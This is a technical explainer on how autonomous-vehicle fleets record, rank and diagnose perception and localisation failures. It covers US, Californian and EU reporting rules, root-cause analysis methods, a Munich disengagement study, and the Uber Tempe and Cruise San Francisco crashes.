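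A car with a detailed map can also detect lanes as it drives and compare them with the map. If the two differ by 40 cm after roadworks, following the detected lane is often right, because the traffic alongside is using the new lines. If old and new markings are both visible, the detected lane may be wrong. Slowing down gives the car time to collect more evidence, such as the positions of cones and the paths of the vehicles ahead.

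## Which events to record

Engineers can diagnose a missed pedestrian or a wrong lane position only if the vehicle saved its sensor data from that moment, and a large fleet cannot save everything. In a June 2021 talk at the CVPR computer vision conference, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described a million clips of about ten seconds each that filled 1.5 petabytes. That is about 150 MB per second of driving, from cars with eight cameras and no lidar.

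At this rate, a car that drives 10 hours a day produces 5.4 TB a day, and a fleet of 1,000 produces 5.4 PB. Each car would need ten days to upload one day's data over a steady 50 Mbit/s mobile connection.

Vehicles therefore use a rolling buffer, a memory that holds the most recent data and continually overwrites the oldest. At 150 MB per second, a 60-second buffer takes up 9 GB. A trigger is a rule for when to save data from the buffer. When one fires, the vehicle might copy the previous 20 seconds and the next 10 into permanent storage. The earlier seconds usually matter most, because a car that brakes hard for a pedestrian 12 m away may have failed to detect them at 40 m. The later seconds can show what an unclear shape was.

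Slow faults do not fit into such a clip. In the earlier example of a slipping camera bracket, the slower drift took about 14 minutes to stand out, and a 30-second clip would cover only its last 0.3 m. A second, much less detailed log of the whole drive solves this. Storing 200 numbers ten times a second, such as the position, its uncertainty and the offsets between sensors, takes less than 300 MB a day.

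### What sets off a recording

Karpathy said that Tesla had written 221 triggers while developing software to replace its radar. Some fired when vision and radar disagreed, when a detection flickered, or when the main camera detected an object that the narrow camera did not. Others fired on physical contradictions, such as a car ahead that seemed to be speeding up with its brake lights on.

Neither Tesla nor its rivals appear to have published anything as detailed since. Waymo's 2025 account of its AI mentions a "Critic" model that flags poor driving by its driverless cars, but does not list the model's criteria. Without published error rates, the comparison below is based on how each trigger works.

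| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses or records needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Failures that did harm, with few false alarms | Near misses, and light contact that the impact sensors do not register |
| Disengagement | Whatever worried the driver or the system's own monitors | Hazards nobody noticed; many takeovers are precautionary |
| Hard braking | Late detections and invented objects | Missed objects for which the car never brakes; ordinary traffic sets it off |
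| Sensor disagreement | Objects that one sensor missed, calibration and timing faults | Objects that every sensor missed; glass and spray set it off |
| Flickering or vanishing object | Unstable detections and dropped tracks | Steady errors; objects that really pass behind a lorry set it off |
| Position jump | Reflected satellite signals, bad map matches | Slow drift |
| Map mismatch | Changed roads, some lost positions | Changes that still resemble the old map |
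| High model uncertainty | Unfamiliar objects | Confident mistakes, and objects that never received a score |
| Shadow-mode difference | Cases in which other software or a person would act differently | Mistakes that both make; harmless differences in style set it off |
| Human report | Odd behaviour that no rule anticipated | Whatever nobody noticed; the time and place may be vague |

A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so its developer loses one of these sources just when failures become more serious. Reports from passengers, remote staff and police officers can partly replace it, but they often arrive hours later. By then the buffer has overwritten the data, unless another trigger fired at the time or the car keeps a day of compressed video.

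Combining conditions makes a trigger much more selective. Tracks often end, mostly because the object has left the scene. If a track ends less than 30 m ahead in the car's own path, with nothing hiding the object, a perception failure is far more likely. This narrower rule needs a correct estimate of what could hide the object, and that estimate also comes from perception.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a vehicle runs software that does not control it and compares the output with what happened. If the software would have braked hard but the driver carries on and nothing happens, the software has probably detected something that isn't there. If the driver brakes hard and the software would have continued, it may have missed a hazard. A developer can collect such cases over millions of kilometres without exposing anyone to the new software's mistakes. According to Karpathy, Tesla went through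 seven rounds of shadow testing for its radar replacement, using the clips from each round to improve the next version.

Comparing the shadow software with the human driver is valid for only a second or two after they first differ. If the software would have braked and the driver did not, the car is soon somewhere the software would not have taken it, so later differences mean little. Drivers also brake for reasons unrelated to hazards, such as a missed turning. In a driverless fleet, developers compare the shadow software with the version that is driving.

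Selva Kumar (2024), in *Continuous Improvement of Driving Automation*, tested a related idea by comparing two complete driving systems as a car followed routes through six simulated towns. Software measured how far the two differed in position, detected objects and planned path, and flagged a scene when a measure crossed a threshold. The software found cases of tailgating and inconsistent position estimates, but it also produced false alarms and missed hazards. In one scene, the difference in object counts crossed the threshold because one system had listed objects on the pavement. Such a difference may not affect the driving, so an object count is a poor trigger unless it includes only objects near the car's path.

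### Five thousand clips, 500 viewings

If each of the 1,000 vehicles drives 10 hours a day and a trigger fires every two hours of driving, the fleet saves 5,000 clips a day. At 30 seconds each, the clips contain 0.4% of the day's driving and take up 22.5 TB. Each car can upload its five clips in about an hour.

Suppose 100 of 5,000 clips, or 2%, show real failures. Reviewers who can view only 500 clips would find about ten of these failures by choosing at random. If a ranking placed 80 of the 100 in the first 500, 16% of the clips they viewed would show real failures, eight times the average.

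Past results for each trigger provide a simple ranking. These yields are illustrative.

| Trigger | Clips a day | Real failures |
|---|---|---|
| Position jump | 200 | 30 (15%) |
| Sensor disagreement | 1,800 | 45 (2.5%) |
| Hard braking | 3,000 | 25 (0.8%) |

Reviewers who view all 200 position jumps and 300 of the disagreements will find about 37 failures instead of ten. But they will view no hard-braking clips, so they will miss all 25 failures in those clips and will not learn if a software update has doubled that number.

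A better ranking scores each clip by both the probability that it shows a real failure and the harm that the failure could cause. Suppose one clip has a 10% chance of showing a real failure at 15 km/h and another has a 3% chance of showing one at 100 km/h. If harm grows roughly with the square of speed, the expected harm is about 13 times greater for the second clip, so it deserves attention first.

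Duplicates waste even more viewing time than false alarms. If one steel bridge triggers recordings in 60 cars a day, reviewers need to see only two or three of those clips, along with the count. Grouping clips by place and trigger before ranking them gives reviewers time to watch something new.

Reviewers should also watch some clips that ranked low. Suppose that each day they choose 450 clips by rank and 50 at random from the other 4,550. If those 4,550 contain 45 failures, reviewers will find about one in the random clips every two days, or 15 a month. That is enough for a rough estimate of how many failures the ranking misses.

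### When every sensor misses the object

Even a perfect ranking can only order the clips that were saved. If a cyclist is missing from both the camera's and the lidar's list of objects, the two lists agree and the disagreement trigger does not fire. The cyclist also has no confidence score to drop or track to flicker, and the car does not brake, so triggers based on those signals do not fire either. Shadow software trained on the same data may well miss the cyclist too. Unless there is a crash or somebody complains, the buffer overwrites the event a minute later.

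This gap is large, judging by Cao and colleagues' comparison of a camera detector and a lidar detector on nuScenes. Of the objects that at least one detector missed, half were missed by both. The share was 18% within 10 m of the car, where objects matter most. Whole driving systems can also miss the same object, as both systems did with a bicycle in one of Selva Kumar's simulated scenes.

Later frames recover some of these cases. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h first detects a pedestrian 12 m away on a pavement, with nothing blocking its view. The pedestrian must have been in view earlier, so the late detection can serve as a trigger. Software can then follow the track backwards through the clip and mark where the pedestrian was at 40 m, two seconds before the car detected them. This fails if the car drives past without ever detecting the pedestrian.

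Other vehicles can help identify missed objects that are stationary. If ten cars detect a sofa in a lane and the thin log of an eleventh shows that it drove through the same place without listing anything, the eleventh car probably missed the sofa. By the time the fleet's server makes that comparison, the car's rolling buffer will have overwritten the footage. The car could instead keep compressed video on board until the evening in case the server requests part of it. At 1 MB per second, ten hours of driving would take up 36 GB. This method helps least with pedestrians, who are most at risk, because they will have walked on before the next car arrives.

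Only random samples can give an unbiased failure rate, because every other source depends on a trigger. However, they are a slow way to find individual failures. Suppose each car has one failure per 100 hours that sets off no trigger. The fleet then has 100 such failures a day, as many as its triggers catch, but a random 30-second clip has only a one-in-12,000 chance of containing one. Reviewers who watch 50 random clips a day would find one about every eight months.

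Offline models make random samples far more useful. A network on a server can be much larger than one in a car, can spend minutes on a clip, and can use later frames to interpret earlier ones. Tesla was already using later frames this way to label clips in 2021. If the fleet uploads 5,000 random clips a day in addition to the 5,000 triggered ones, such a model could find one of these failures every two or three days and send reviewers only the differences between its list of objects and the car's. It cannot recover an object that left no trace in the raw data, and if its training examples contained few people standing partly behind vans, it may miss the same people the car does.

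### What a clip must contain

A saved video lets a reviewer watch an event. To replay it, engineers must feed the data through the software again and get the same result, which requires much more:

- Raw data from every sensor. Heavy video compression can erase the faint outline that a detector missed, so the replay would test an easier or harder scene than the real one.
- The time at which each sensor measured and the time at which its data reached the computer. Without both, a late lidar scan looks like a misplaced object.
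- The calibration in use at that moment, including any automatic corrections. Today's calibration file may already contain the repair.
- The exact versions of the software, the trained networks and the map, since a fleet may run several at once and update its maps daily.
- Intermediate outputs, meaning detections, tracks, the position estimate with its protection level, and the planned path. Detections just below the threshold belong here too. In the earlier example of the dark, stopped car, the camera detector's confidence of 0.25 would be the only sign that it had responded to the car at all.
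- The commands sent to the steering and brakes, any action by a person, and the name and settings of the trigger.

Before drawing conclusions from a replayed record, engineers can check it by running the same software on it and comparing the new list of objects with the stored one. If the lists differ, something is missing from the record or the software's result depends on small variations in timing.

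TRL, a British transport research company, has studied how little data a vehicle may record. TRL's *Minimum Dataset Specification* reviews how road, air, rail and marine transport record data for safety monitoring, to find practices that would suit low-speed automated vehicles. TRL's *Preparing for UN ADS regulation* describes separate work on a recorder called the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). The company listed the data available in an automated vehicle and had collision investigators sort it into "must haves" and "nice to haves". It then wrote a specification for each priority item, weighing its value to an investigator against the burden of recording it.

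That is a sensible way to write a legal minimum, because every manufacturer will have to pay for whatever is on the list, but replay requires more data. An investigator may need to establish only that the system was on and did not brake for a pedestrian, while the engineer who has to correct the detector also needs the pixels and laser points.

### What US law requires

Crash reports in the United States follow NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It applies to crashes on public roads if the automation was engaged, or someone tried to engage it, at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. Reporting requirements are stricter for Levels 3 to 5 than for Level 2.

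| What happened | Levels 3 to 5 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital transport, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, none of the above | Within five days | No report |
| Only property damage, over $1,000 | Monthly | No report |
| Less damage, but the car was alone or struck something | Monthly | No report |
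| Less damage, and another vehicle struck the car | No report | No report |
| Near miss | No report | No report |

The five days start when the company learns of the crash, even if it learns from an unverified news story. Late or false reports can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep these rules unchanged while it prepares to turn the order into a permanent regulation, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). The agency expects 9,574 reports a year, including updates. It declined to add near misses or successful automated interventions because of the extra work for companies. Because it uses the reports as an early warning of defects and not to compare companies, it also declined to collect mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

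The reporting thresholds can exclude crashes caused by false detections. If a driverless car brakes for something that isn't there and the car behind bumps it, causing $900 of damage, the company doesn't have to report the crash. For a Level 2 car, even a much heavier collision need not be reported if no airbag deploys and nobody goes to hospital. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the 2025 order for dropping Level 2 crashes that led only to a tow-away. NHTSA responds that minor crashes seldom yield useful leads and that it also draws on complaints and media reports. That is reasonable for finding serious defects quickly, but a pattern of false braking might first appear in single low-speed bumps.

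The public sees even less, because companies may ask NHTSA to withhold the version of the automation, whether the car was inside its operational design domain (ODD), and the written account of what happened. These are the entries on the form most likely to point to a perception or localisation failure.

### California's 2026 change

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) replaced its automated driving rules on 28 April 2026. A hearing paper from the California State Assembly (2026) calls this the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless vehicles in 2018. Companies testing with a driver no longer have to report every disengagement, only takeovers in response to a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old reports gave no meaningful insight into safety because they mixed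 failures with routine and precautionary takeovers.

The new definition may exclude the most important perception failures, although the old numbers were hard to interpret. If a test driver brakes because the detector missed a pedestrian while every part worked to specification, a company could argue that nothing had malfunctioned or degraded. Such a miss is a functional insufficiency, which a reporting rule based on failures covers less clearly than it covers faults.

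Other new reports cover part of the gap. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists hard-braking events, immobilised vehicles and miles travelled, which will let analysts calculate rates that they cannot get from the federal data. Hard-braking reports should reveal many false and late detections, but not hazards that the car passed without reacting. Since 1 July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when they see an apparent traffic violation by an automated vehicle, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Inside Global Tech. These notices are, in effect, a trigger that does not depend on the car's sensors.

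California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a vehicle in public service to store sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, and requires the company to preserve the data for three years. This applies only to collisions, so data from a near miss is kept only if the event sets off one of the company's own recording triggers.

### Europe and the UN rules

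In the EU, all new cars sold since July 2024 must have an event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around a crash. For fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 also requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report safety-relevant occurrences to the authorities.

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) that logs when the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre or detected a collision. This log can show whether the driver or the system was driving, but it cannot show why the system failed to brake, because it does not contain the system's list of detected objects. The monitoring duty in the global UN rules of June 2026 covers automated driving more broadly.

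### Privacy

Street recordings contain faces, number plates and the routes of identifiable people, most of whom never agreed to be recorded. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for such recordings, may collect only what its purpose requires, and must delete them when it no longer needs them. A clip of a crash is easy to justify, but random samples are harder because most show only people going about their day. Without random samples, however, a developer cannot estimate what its recording triggers miss.

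Blurring faces protects people but changes the pixels, so a detector may give a different result on the blurred clip. One compromise is to show reviewers a blurred copy, keep the original under restricted access for replay, and delete it once the investigation and any legal retention period are over. Engineers need exact locations to investigate bad map matches, but a log that includes where a car spends every night can identify its owner even after the name is removed. Cutting the start and end off each private journey removes most of this risk but also discards any failures close to home.

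## Tracing a recorded event to its cause

A clip of a car braking late for a cyclist does not show why it braked late. The detector may have missed the cyclist, the tracker may have dropped them, the planner may have expected them to move away, or the brakes may have responded slowly. Engineers can usually tell these apart if the vehicle saved its intermediate outputs (see "Which events to record") and they work through the record in order:

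1. Rebuild the timeline. Put every sensor reading, software output and command on one clock.
2. Establish what was really there, using later frames, hand labels or measurements at the site.
3. Compare this with each stage's output, from raw data through detections, tracks, position and prediction to the plan and the brake command.
4. Find the first output that was wrong.
5. Replace it with the correct output, run the later stages again, and see whether the outcome changes.

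People are tempted to skip the fifth step. Almost any log contains harmless mistakes, such as a parked van listed as a lorry, and an error that came shortly before a crash did not necessarily cause it.

### Why the first error may not be the only cause

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a cyclist who has stopped in its lane. The car is programmed to start braking 25 m from the cyclist, decelerating at 7 m/s².

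| Distance to cyclist | Detector | Tracker | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 m | Loses the cyclist in the shadow of a bridge | Keeps the track | Still plans to brake at 25 m |
| 28 m | Has found nothing for 0.5 s | Deletes the track, as specified | Cancels the braking |
| 18 m | Finds the cyclist again | Waits 0.4 s to confirm a new track | Holds its speed |
| 13 m | Finds the cyclist | Reports the cyclist | Brakes, and the car hits at about 13 km/h |

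The detector produces the first wrong output, at 35 m. If engineers fill in the missing detections and replay the event, the car stops 11 m short of the cyclist. The car also stops there if they leave the detector unchanged and let the tracker keep an unseen object for 1.5 s. The tracker worked to specification, so an engineer who stopped looking at the first wrong output would not have considered changing it.

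In this example, removing either condition would have prevented the collision. In other cases, each fault can be sufficient to cause the collision by itself. If a bug also made the tracker discard every cyclist, correct detections would not prevent the collision, and an engineer who replaced only the detector's output would wrongly conclude that the detector was not at fault. The engineer needs to replace the detector's and tracker's outputs, first separately and then together.

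A module can also produce a wrong output because its input was wrong. To check, engineers give it correct input. If its output is still wrong, it has a fault of its own.

Like a shadow-mode comparison, replay stops being valid soon after the corrected software would have driven differently. Replay can show whether the cyclist now appears in the list of objects, but determining whether the car would have stopped requires a simulator or, in simple cases, the stopping-distance formula. Replacing an output with the exact truth shows where a correct output would have prevented the failure, but it doesn't show that any real detector could have produced that output from three laser points.

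### Automating the search

Wang, Zhou and colleagues automated much of this procedure in *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. Their method, IRCA, works on object-list fusion, in which every module outputs a list that software can compare with the truth. IRCA looks for missing objects, invented objects, wrong classes, and wrong values such as position or size.

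IRCA starts with a diagram of which module feeds which. Where branches meet, it replaces the output of the shortest branch with the true list of objects and runs the system again. If the merged list is now correct, IRCA keeps that branch for closer study and drops the others. If the merged list is still wrong, IRCA drops that branch and marks the merging module as faulty, because the module received a correct list and did not use it.

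This leaves a chain of suspect modules. IRCA corrects the first half of the chain and reruns the check for the failure. If the failure persists, the second half contains a fault. IRCA then examines the first half separately, using the output at the midpoint, so that a fault late in the chain cannot hide an earlier one. It keeps dividing the chain until it has determined whether each module is at fault.

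Most of the tests ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulator. Seven groups of scenarios reproduced faults that developers had reported on GitHub, such as failures to recognise buses, traffic cones, and cyclists close to a car. Twelve more groups, with 100 scenarios each, contained one or two faults the researchers had injected. Recall is the share of faulty modules that a method identified, and the F1 score combines recall with precision. AID, an earlier debugging method, had the best F1 scores of the three methods used for comparison.

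| Scenarios | IRCA recall | IRCA F1 | AID recall | AID F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults reported by developers | 95.1% | 95.4% | 65.4% | 75.0% |
| One injected fault | 97.5% | 96.7% | 91.3% | 94.2% |
| Two injected faults | 89.8% | 88.6% | 47.7% | 63.6% |

AID assumes a single root cause, which explains why it found just under half of the faulty modules when there were two. IRCA needed about three replacements and 4.7 minutes for a typical reported fault. At that speed, one computer could analyse the 80 real failures in the earlier clip-ranking example in a little over six hours, though someone would first have to establish which objects were actually present in each clip.

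The headline score of 95.4% depends on how the researchers scored the answers. A fusion system can miss an object through several branches at once, and IRCA received full credit for correctly describing any one of them. For the pipeline that fuses camera and lidar, its F1 score was 97.5% under that rule but 78.3% when the correct answer included the faulty modules in every branch. A third rule, which averages the scores against each branch, gave 65.4%, but it penalises even a perfect description of one branch. The 78.3% is more relevant to a developer who wants to know everything that needs repair.

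Wang and colleagues also drove a real car with one lidar and one camera through a small residential area and recorded two failures. In one, the car missed a pedestrian standing next to a parked car 13 m ahead. IRCA traced this to the module that groups lidar points into objects, and the pedestrian appeared when that module's output was replaced. In the other, the car missed a traffic cone 10 m ahead. The cone appeared after they corrected both the lidar detection network and a later module that validates obstacles. IRCA also identified every faulty module in ten scenarios on Baidu's Apollo.

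Wang and colleagues leave open how to handle faults that cause a failure only in combination, and report finding no such case in Autoware. But the missed pedestrian they describe looks like one. The system also had a lidar detection network that could have found the pedestrian, so both branches had to fail for the system to miss them. If a developer repairs only the branch that IRCA identifies, the other stays weak, and the system has less redundancy than appears from its diagram.

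One of their simulated cases shows why the search for a cause should not stop at perception. A car got stuck in front of an uphill ramp because its planner treated the road surface as an obstacle. The list of objects was correct, but the planner was also reading the unfiltered lidar points, so the failure only looked like a perception error.

All seven groups of reported faults involved missed objects, so the evidence on objects that were falsely detected or put in the wrong place comes mainly from injected faults. The method also needs separate modules with readable outputs, which a single network that maps pixels to a trajectory lacks.

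### Thirty disengagements in Munich

IRCA starts from a known perception failure, whereas a test fleet starts from a list of human takeovers, many of which have nothing to do with perception. In *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026) traced every disengagement of a research vehicle in the Munich area. The vehicle, a Volkswagen van with cameras and lidars, ran an adapted version of Autoware. Over four days in September 2025, it made 26 rides on a suburban route of up to 9.9 km, covering 236 km on city streets, rural roads and a highway.

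| Main cause | Disengagements | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 12 (40%) | Eight lost objects, four traffic-light errors |
| Planning | 8 (26.7%) | Six times stuck behind parked vehicles, two late reactions to hidden vehicles |
| Safety driver | 6 (20%) | Unnecessary interventions |
| Hardware | 3 (10%) | Lost connection between the software and the vehicle |
| Localisation | 1 (3.3%) | Position drifted by about 2 m |

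In all eight cases of lost objects, the system stopped tracking an object that was still there. One was a bus directly ahead, and the planner responded by accelerating into the space the bus occupied. An average detection score hardly reflects dropped tracks like these.

The traffic-light classifier classified a red light as green or off three times and once failed to recognise a green one. The van passed the other 312 of 316 lights without a disengagement, a success rate of 98.7%. The full route has 13 lights, so at this error rate about one full trip in seven would include an error.

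The 2 m drift occurred on the highway and was three and a half times the freeway alert limit of 0.57 m derived earlier. It persisted until the team had to end the ride. They could not establish whether the sensor measurements were wrong or the software had processed them wrongly. They suspect the satellite positioning because the drift happened only once, but this is weak evidence, since a rare software fault could also occur only once in 26 rides. The log did not contain enough information to choose between the general causes of drift covered under "How a vehicle loses its position".

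The two hidden-vehicle cases show how planning failures are distinguished from perception failures. In one, the van was turning left when an oncoming car emerged from behind a bus. No sensor could have detected that car earlier, so Seegert and colleagues count perception as correct and attribute the failure to the planner, which did not allow for hidden traffic. The team had switched off Autoware's modules for hidden road users because they did not work well enough on this route.

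### How serious each one was

The study also sorts disengagements into five classes of severity:

- **Critical safety failure:** without the intervention, a crash or another serious hazard was highly probable.
- **Precautionary:** the system misbehaved for a while but would probably have recovered.
- **Regulatory violation:** the car was about to break a traffic rule, with no immediate physical danger.
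- **Operational deadlock:** the car stopped safely but could not continue.
- **False positive intervention:** the car was driving safely and legally, and the driver need not have acted.

Judging by their descriptions, eight of the events were deadlocks, three were regulatory violations and six were unnecessary. The remaining 13 were critical or precautionary, and include two lost connections mid-turn, after which the van nearly hit the edge of the road.

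These classes describe how an event turned out, not how dangerous the fault is. The three misread red lights count as regulatory violations because nothing was in immediate danger. The same error with a lorry coming from the side would be a critical failure, but it would need the same repair.

Each class also depends on a judgement about what would have happened without the intervention. One expert made that judgement from the logs, without asking the drivers or replaying the events with the intervention removed. Five of the six unnecessary interventions happened as the van approached an object it had already detected. The driver probably could not tell that the van had detected it, and had already seen the system lose track of a bus, so taking over was not unreasonable.

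### How far the Munich figures reach

The percentages are rough because there were only 30 events. If the events were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be 23% to 59% for perception's share and almost zero to 17% for localisation's. They were not fully independent, because the van drove the same streets repeatedly. All six deadlocks behind parked vehicles happened on the last stretch of the route, so planning's share partly reflects how people park there.

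The test also took place in daytime, with nothing worse than light rain. Seegert and colleagues left out two more rides because they knew the lidar detector was not working. That makes sense for a study of normal operation, but including those rides could have raised the share of failures attributed to perception. The system could not detect when it had exceeded its limits, so the list contains only failures that a person noticed.

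### Why company counts compare poorly

The van averaged one disengagement every 7.9 km. Excluding unnecessary interventions and deadlocks gives one every 15 km, and counting only critical and precautionary events gives one every 18 km. All three figures come from the same van on the same four days, so two companies with equally good software can report very different numbers if they use different definitions.

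California's annual disengagement reports, the usual source for such comparisons, have drawn criticism for ambiguous definitions, inconsistent reporting and a lack of technical detail. Seegert and colleagues cite disengagement rates from those reports that range from 0.0002 to 3 per mile. The Munich van's rate of 0.2 per mile falls inside that range, but the range is too wide for this to be much evidence of how well the van performs.

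Where a company tests also affects its disengagement rate. Disengagements in Munich were much more common at low speed, near traffic lights and stationary objects, so a company can lower its rate by adding motorway mileage without improving its system. A cautious driver takes over more often, which makes the test safer but raises the count, and a company under pressure to report a low number has a reason to let its drivers wait longer before taking over. California has since dropped routine takeovers from its reports, so figures from before and after the change aren't comparable.

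Disengagement counts are more useful within one programme, if the route, the drivers and the definition of a disengagement stay the same. Even then, the causes usually matter more than the total.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a modified Volvo with a safety operator behind the wheel. The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

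| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown) | Static | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between along the next lane and static | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
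| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

Because of the camera's limits, the dashcam video understated how visible the pedestrian was. In the video, the pedestrian appears only about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. Four nights later, under the same lighting, a police officer driving the crash vehicle at walking pace could see a person in similar dark clothes from 194 m away.

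The perception error was in classification. Radar detected the pedestrian in good time, when the car was about 107 m away, and the system tracked something at her position until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

The wrong class need not have been fatal, because the software should react to any object moving steadily across a road, even an unknown one. But every time an object's class changed, the software predicted its path without using its tracking history. A new "vehicle" or "bicycle" therefore had no recorded sideways motion, and the software predicted that it would stay put or travel along its lane. It treated objects classed as "other" as static regardless of their history.

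Even a correct classification might not have been enough. The software did not assign a crossing goal to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk, although it could predict from their motion that they would cross if it classified them consistently. The track history therefore mattered for almost any label the software assigned.

At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 m away and travelling at 72 km/h. A rough calculation shows that if the software had predicted the crossing at that point, it could have stopped the car in time by braking at 2.7 m/s², which is much gentler than an emergency stop.

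Uber's planning rules were the next layer. To prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres, the software suppressed braking for one second after it recognised an emergency, without alerting the operator when that second began. Afterwards it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not just to reduce the impact speed.

Removing the one-second delay in braking, the best-known detail of the crash, would not have prevented the collision on its own. The software also limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and let it increase by only 5 m/s² each second. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, about 22 m away, it would still have hit the pedestrian at roughly 50 to 55 km/h instead of 63. Braking immediately at the full 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to about 28 km/h. The limit on how quickly braking could increase therefore mattered at least as much as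 the delay.

The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the automation was driving. The reasons Uber and Volvo gave were that the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance somewhat.

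Uber ran its own replay with software from September 2018. That version classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted the crossing and braked in time. But Uber had changed several elements at once, including path prediction and the suppression of braking, rather than one at a time, so the result does not show which change was decisive.

The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because of distraction by a personal phone, rather than a perception error. The phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The operator looked down six seconds before impact and up again about one second before it. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

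The NTSB identified an inadequate safety culture at Uber's self-driving division as an underlying problem. The division had no dedicated safety manager. It had cut the number of operators per car from two to one in autumn 2017, and it seldom checked the videos that would have shown operators using their phones. The board also listed Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs, as contributing factors.

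These findings are consistent with the software timeline. An engineer repairing the tracker needs to know about the discarded history, while a regulator deciding whether such tests should continue needs to know that the only backup was one unsupervised person with a phone.

### San Francisco, October 2023

The second crash involved a driverless taxi from Cruise, then a General Motors (GM) subsidiary. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then set off again with her underneath and dragged her about 6 m. She survived with severe injuries.

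The technical evidence comes from a partly blacked-out report by Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired. The account of Cruise's conduct comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports into one timeline. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, is openly critical of Cruise.

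| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk against the signal |
| −4.8 s | The predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian suggest a collision, which the software does not consider |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 s | The Cruise car stops tracking her continuously |
| −0.78 s | She enters its lane, 6.6 m ahead |
| −0.25 s | The software commands braking and steering |
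| 0 s | The car hits her at 30 km/h and registers a side impact |
| +1.78 s | The car stops |
| +1.83 s | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| +8.8 s | It stops for good |

The first wrong output came before any contact. The car had been tracking both the pedestrian and the Nissan, and its predictions were consistent with a collision between them, but the software did not check for collisions between other road users. Perception had supplied the necessary information, so the insufficiency was in prediction and planning.

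After the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the software began to classify and track her only intermittently. It eventually braked because something unidentified occupied the space ahead, a sound precaution and the opposite of how Uber's software treated unknown objects. According to Exponent's analysis, the car would have avoided contact if it had braked as soon as she entered the lane. The software braked 0.53 seconds after that, when the car had already covered about 4.4 m of the 6.6 m gap.

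The more consequential perception error concerned where the car had hit her. Exponent, quoted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging a Pedestrian*, explains that inconsistent detections led the collision detection system to place her beside the car instead of in front of it, and so to register a side impact. Koopman adds that the car's body hid much of her from the lidars at that range. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software detected them briefly after the impact but neither classified nor tracked them.

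The map or the car's estimate of its position on it was also wrong. Koopman writes that a mapping error contributed to the decision to move, while Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* describes an error about where the car was. Both may be describing the same fault, but a wrong map and a wrong position estimate need different repairs. The mapping explanation is better supported because Koopman worked from Exponent's full public report.

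The software was designed to try to clear the lane after a side impact. It misclassified this collision as one, and the car began to move again a twentieth of a second after stopping. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over, and could see and hear that it had hit a person. If the car had waited for them, the misclassification would probably have caused no further harm. Either a correct position for the pedestrian or a rule against moving after a collision could have prevented the dragging, which is the same pattern as in the cyclist example.

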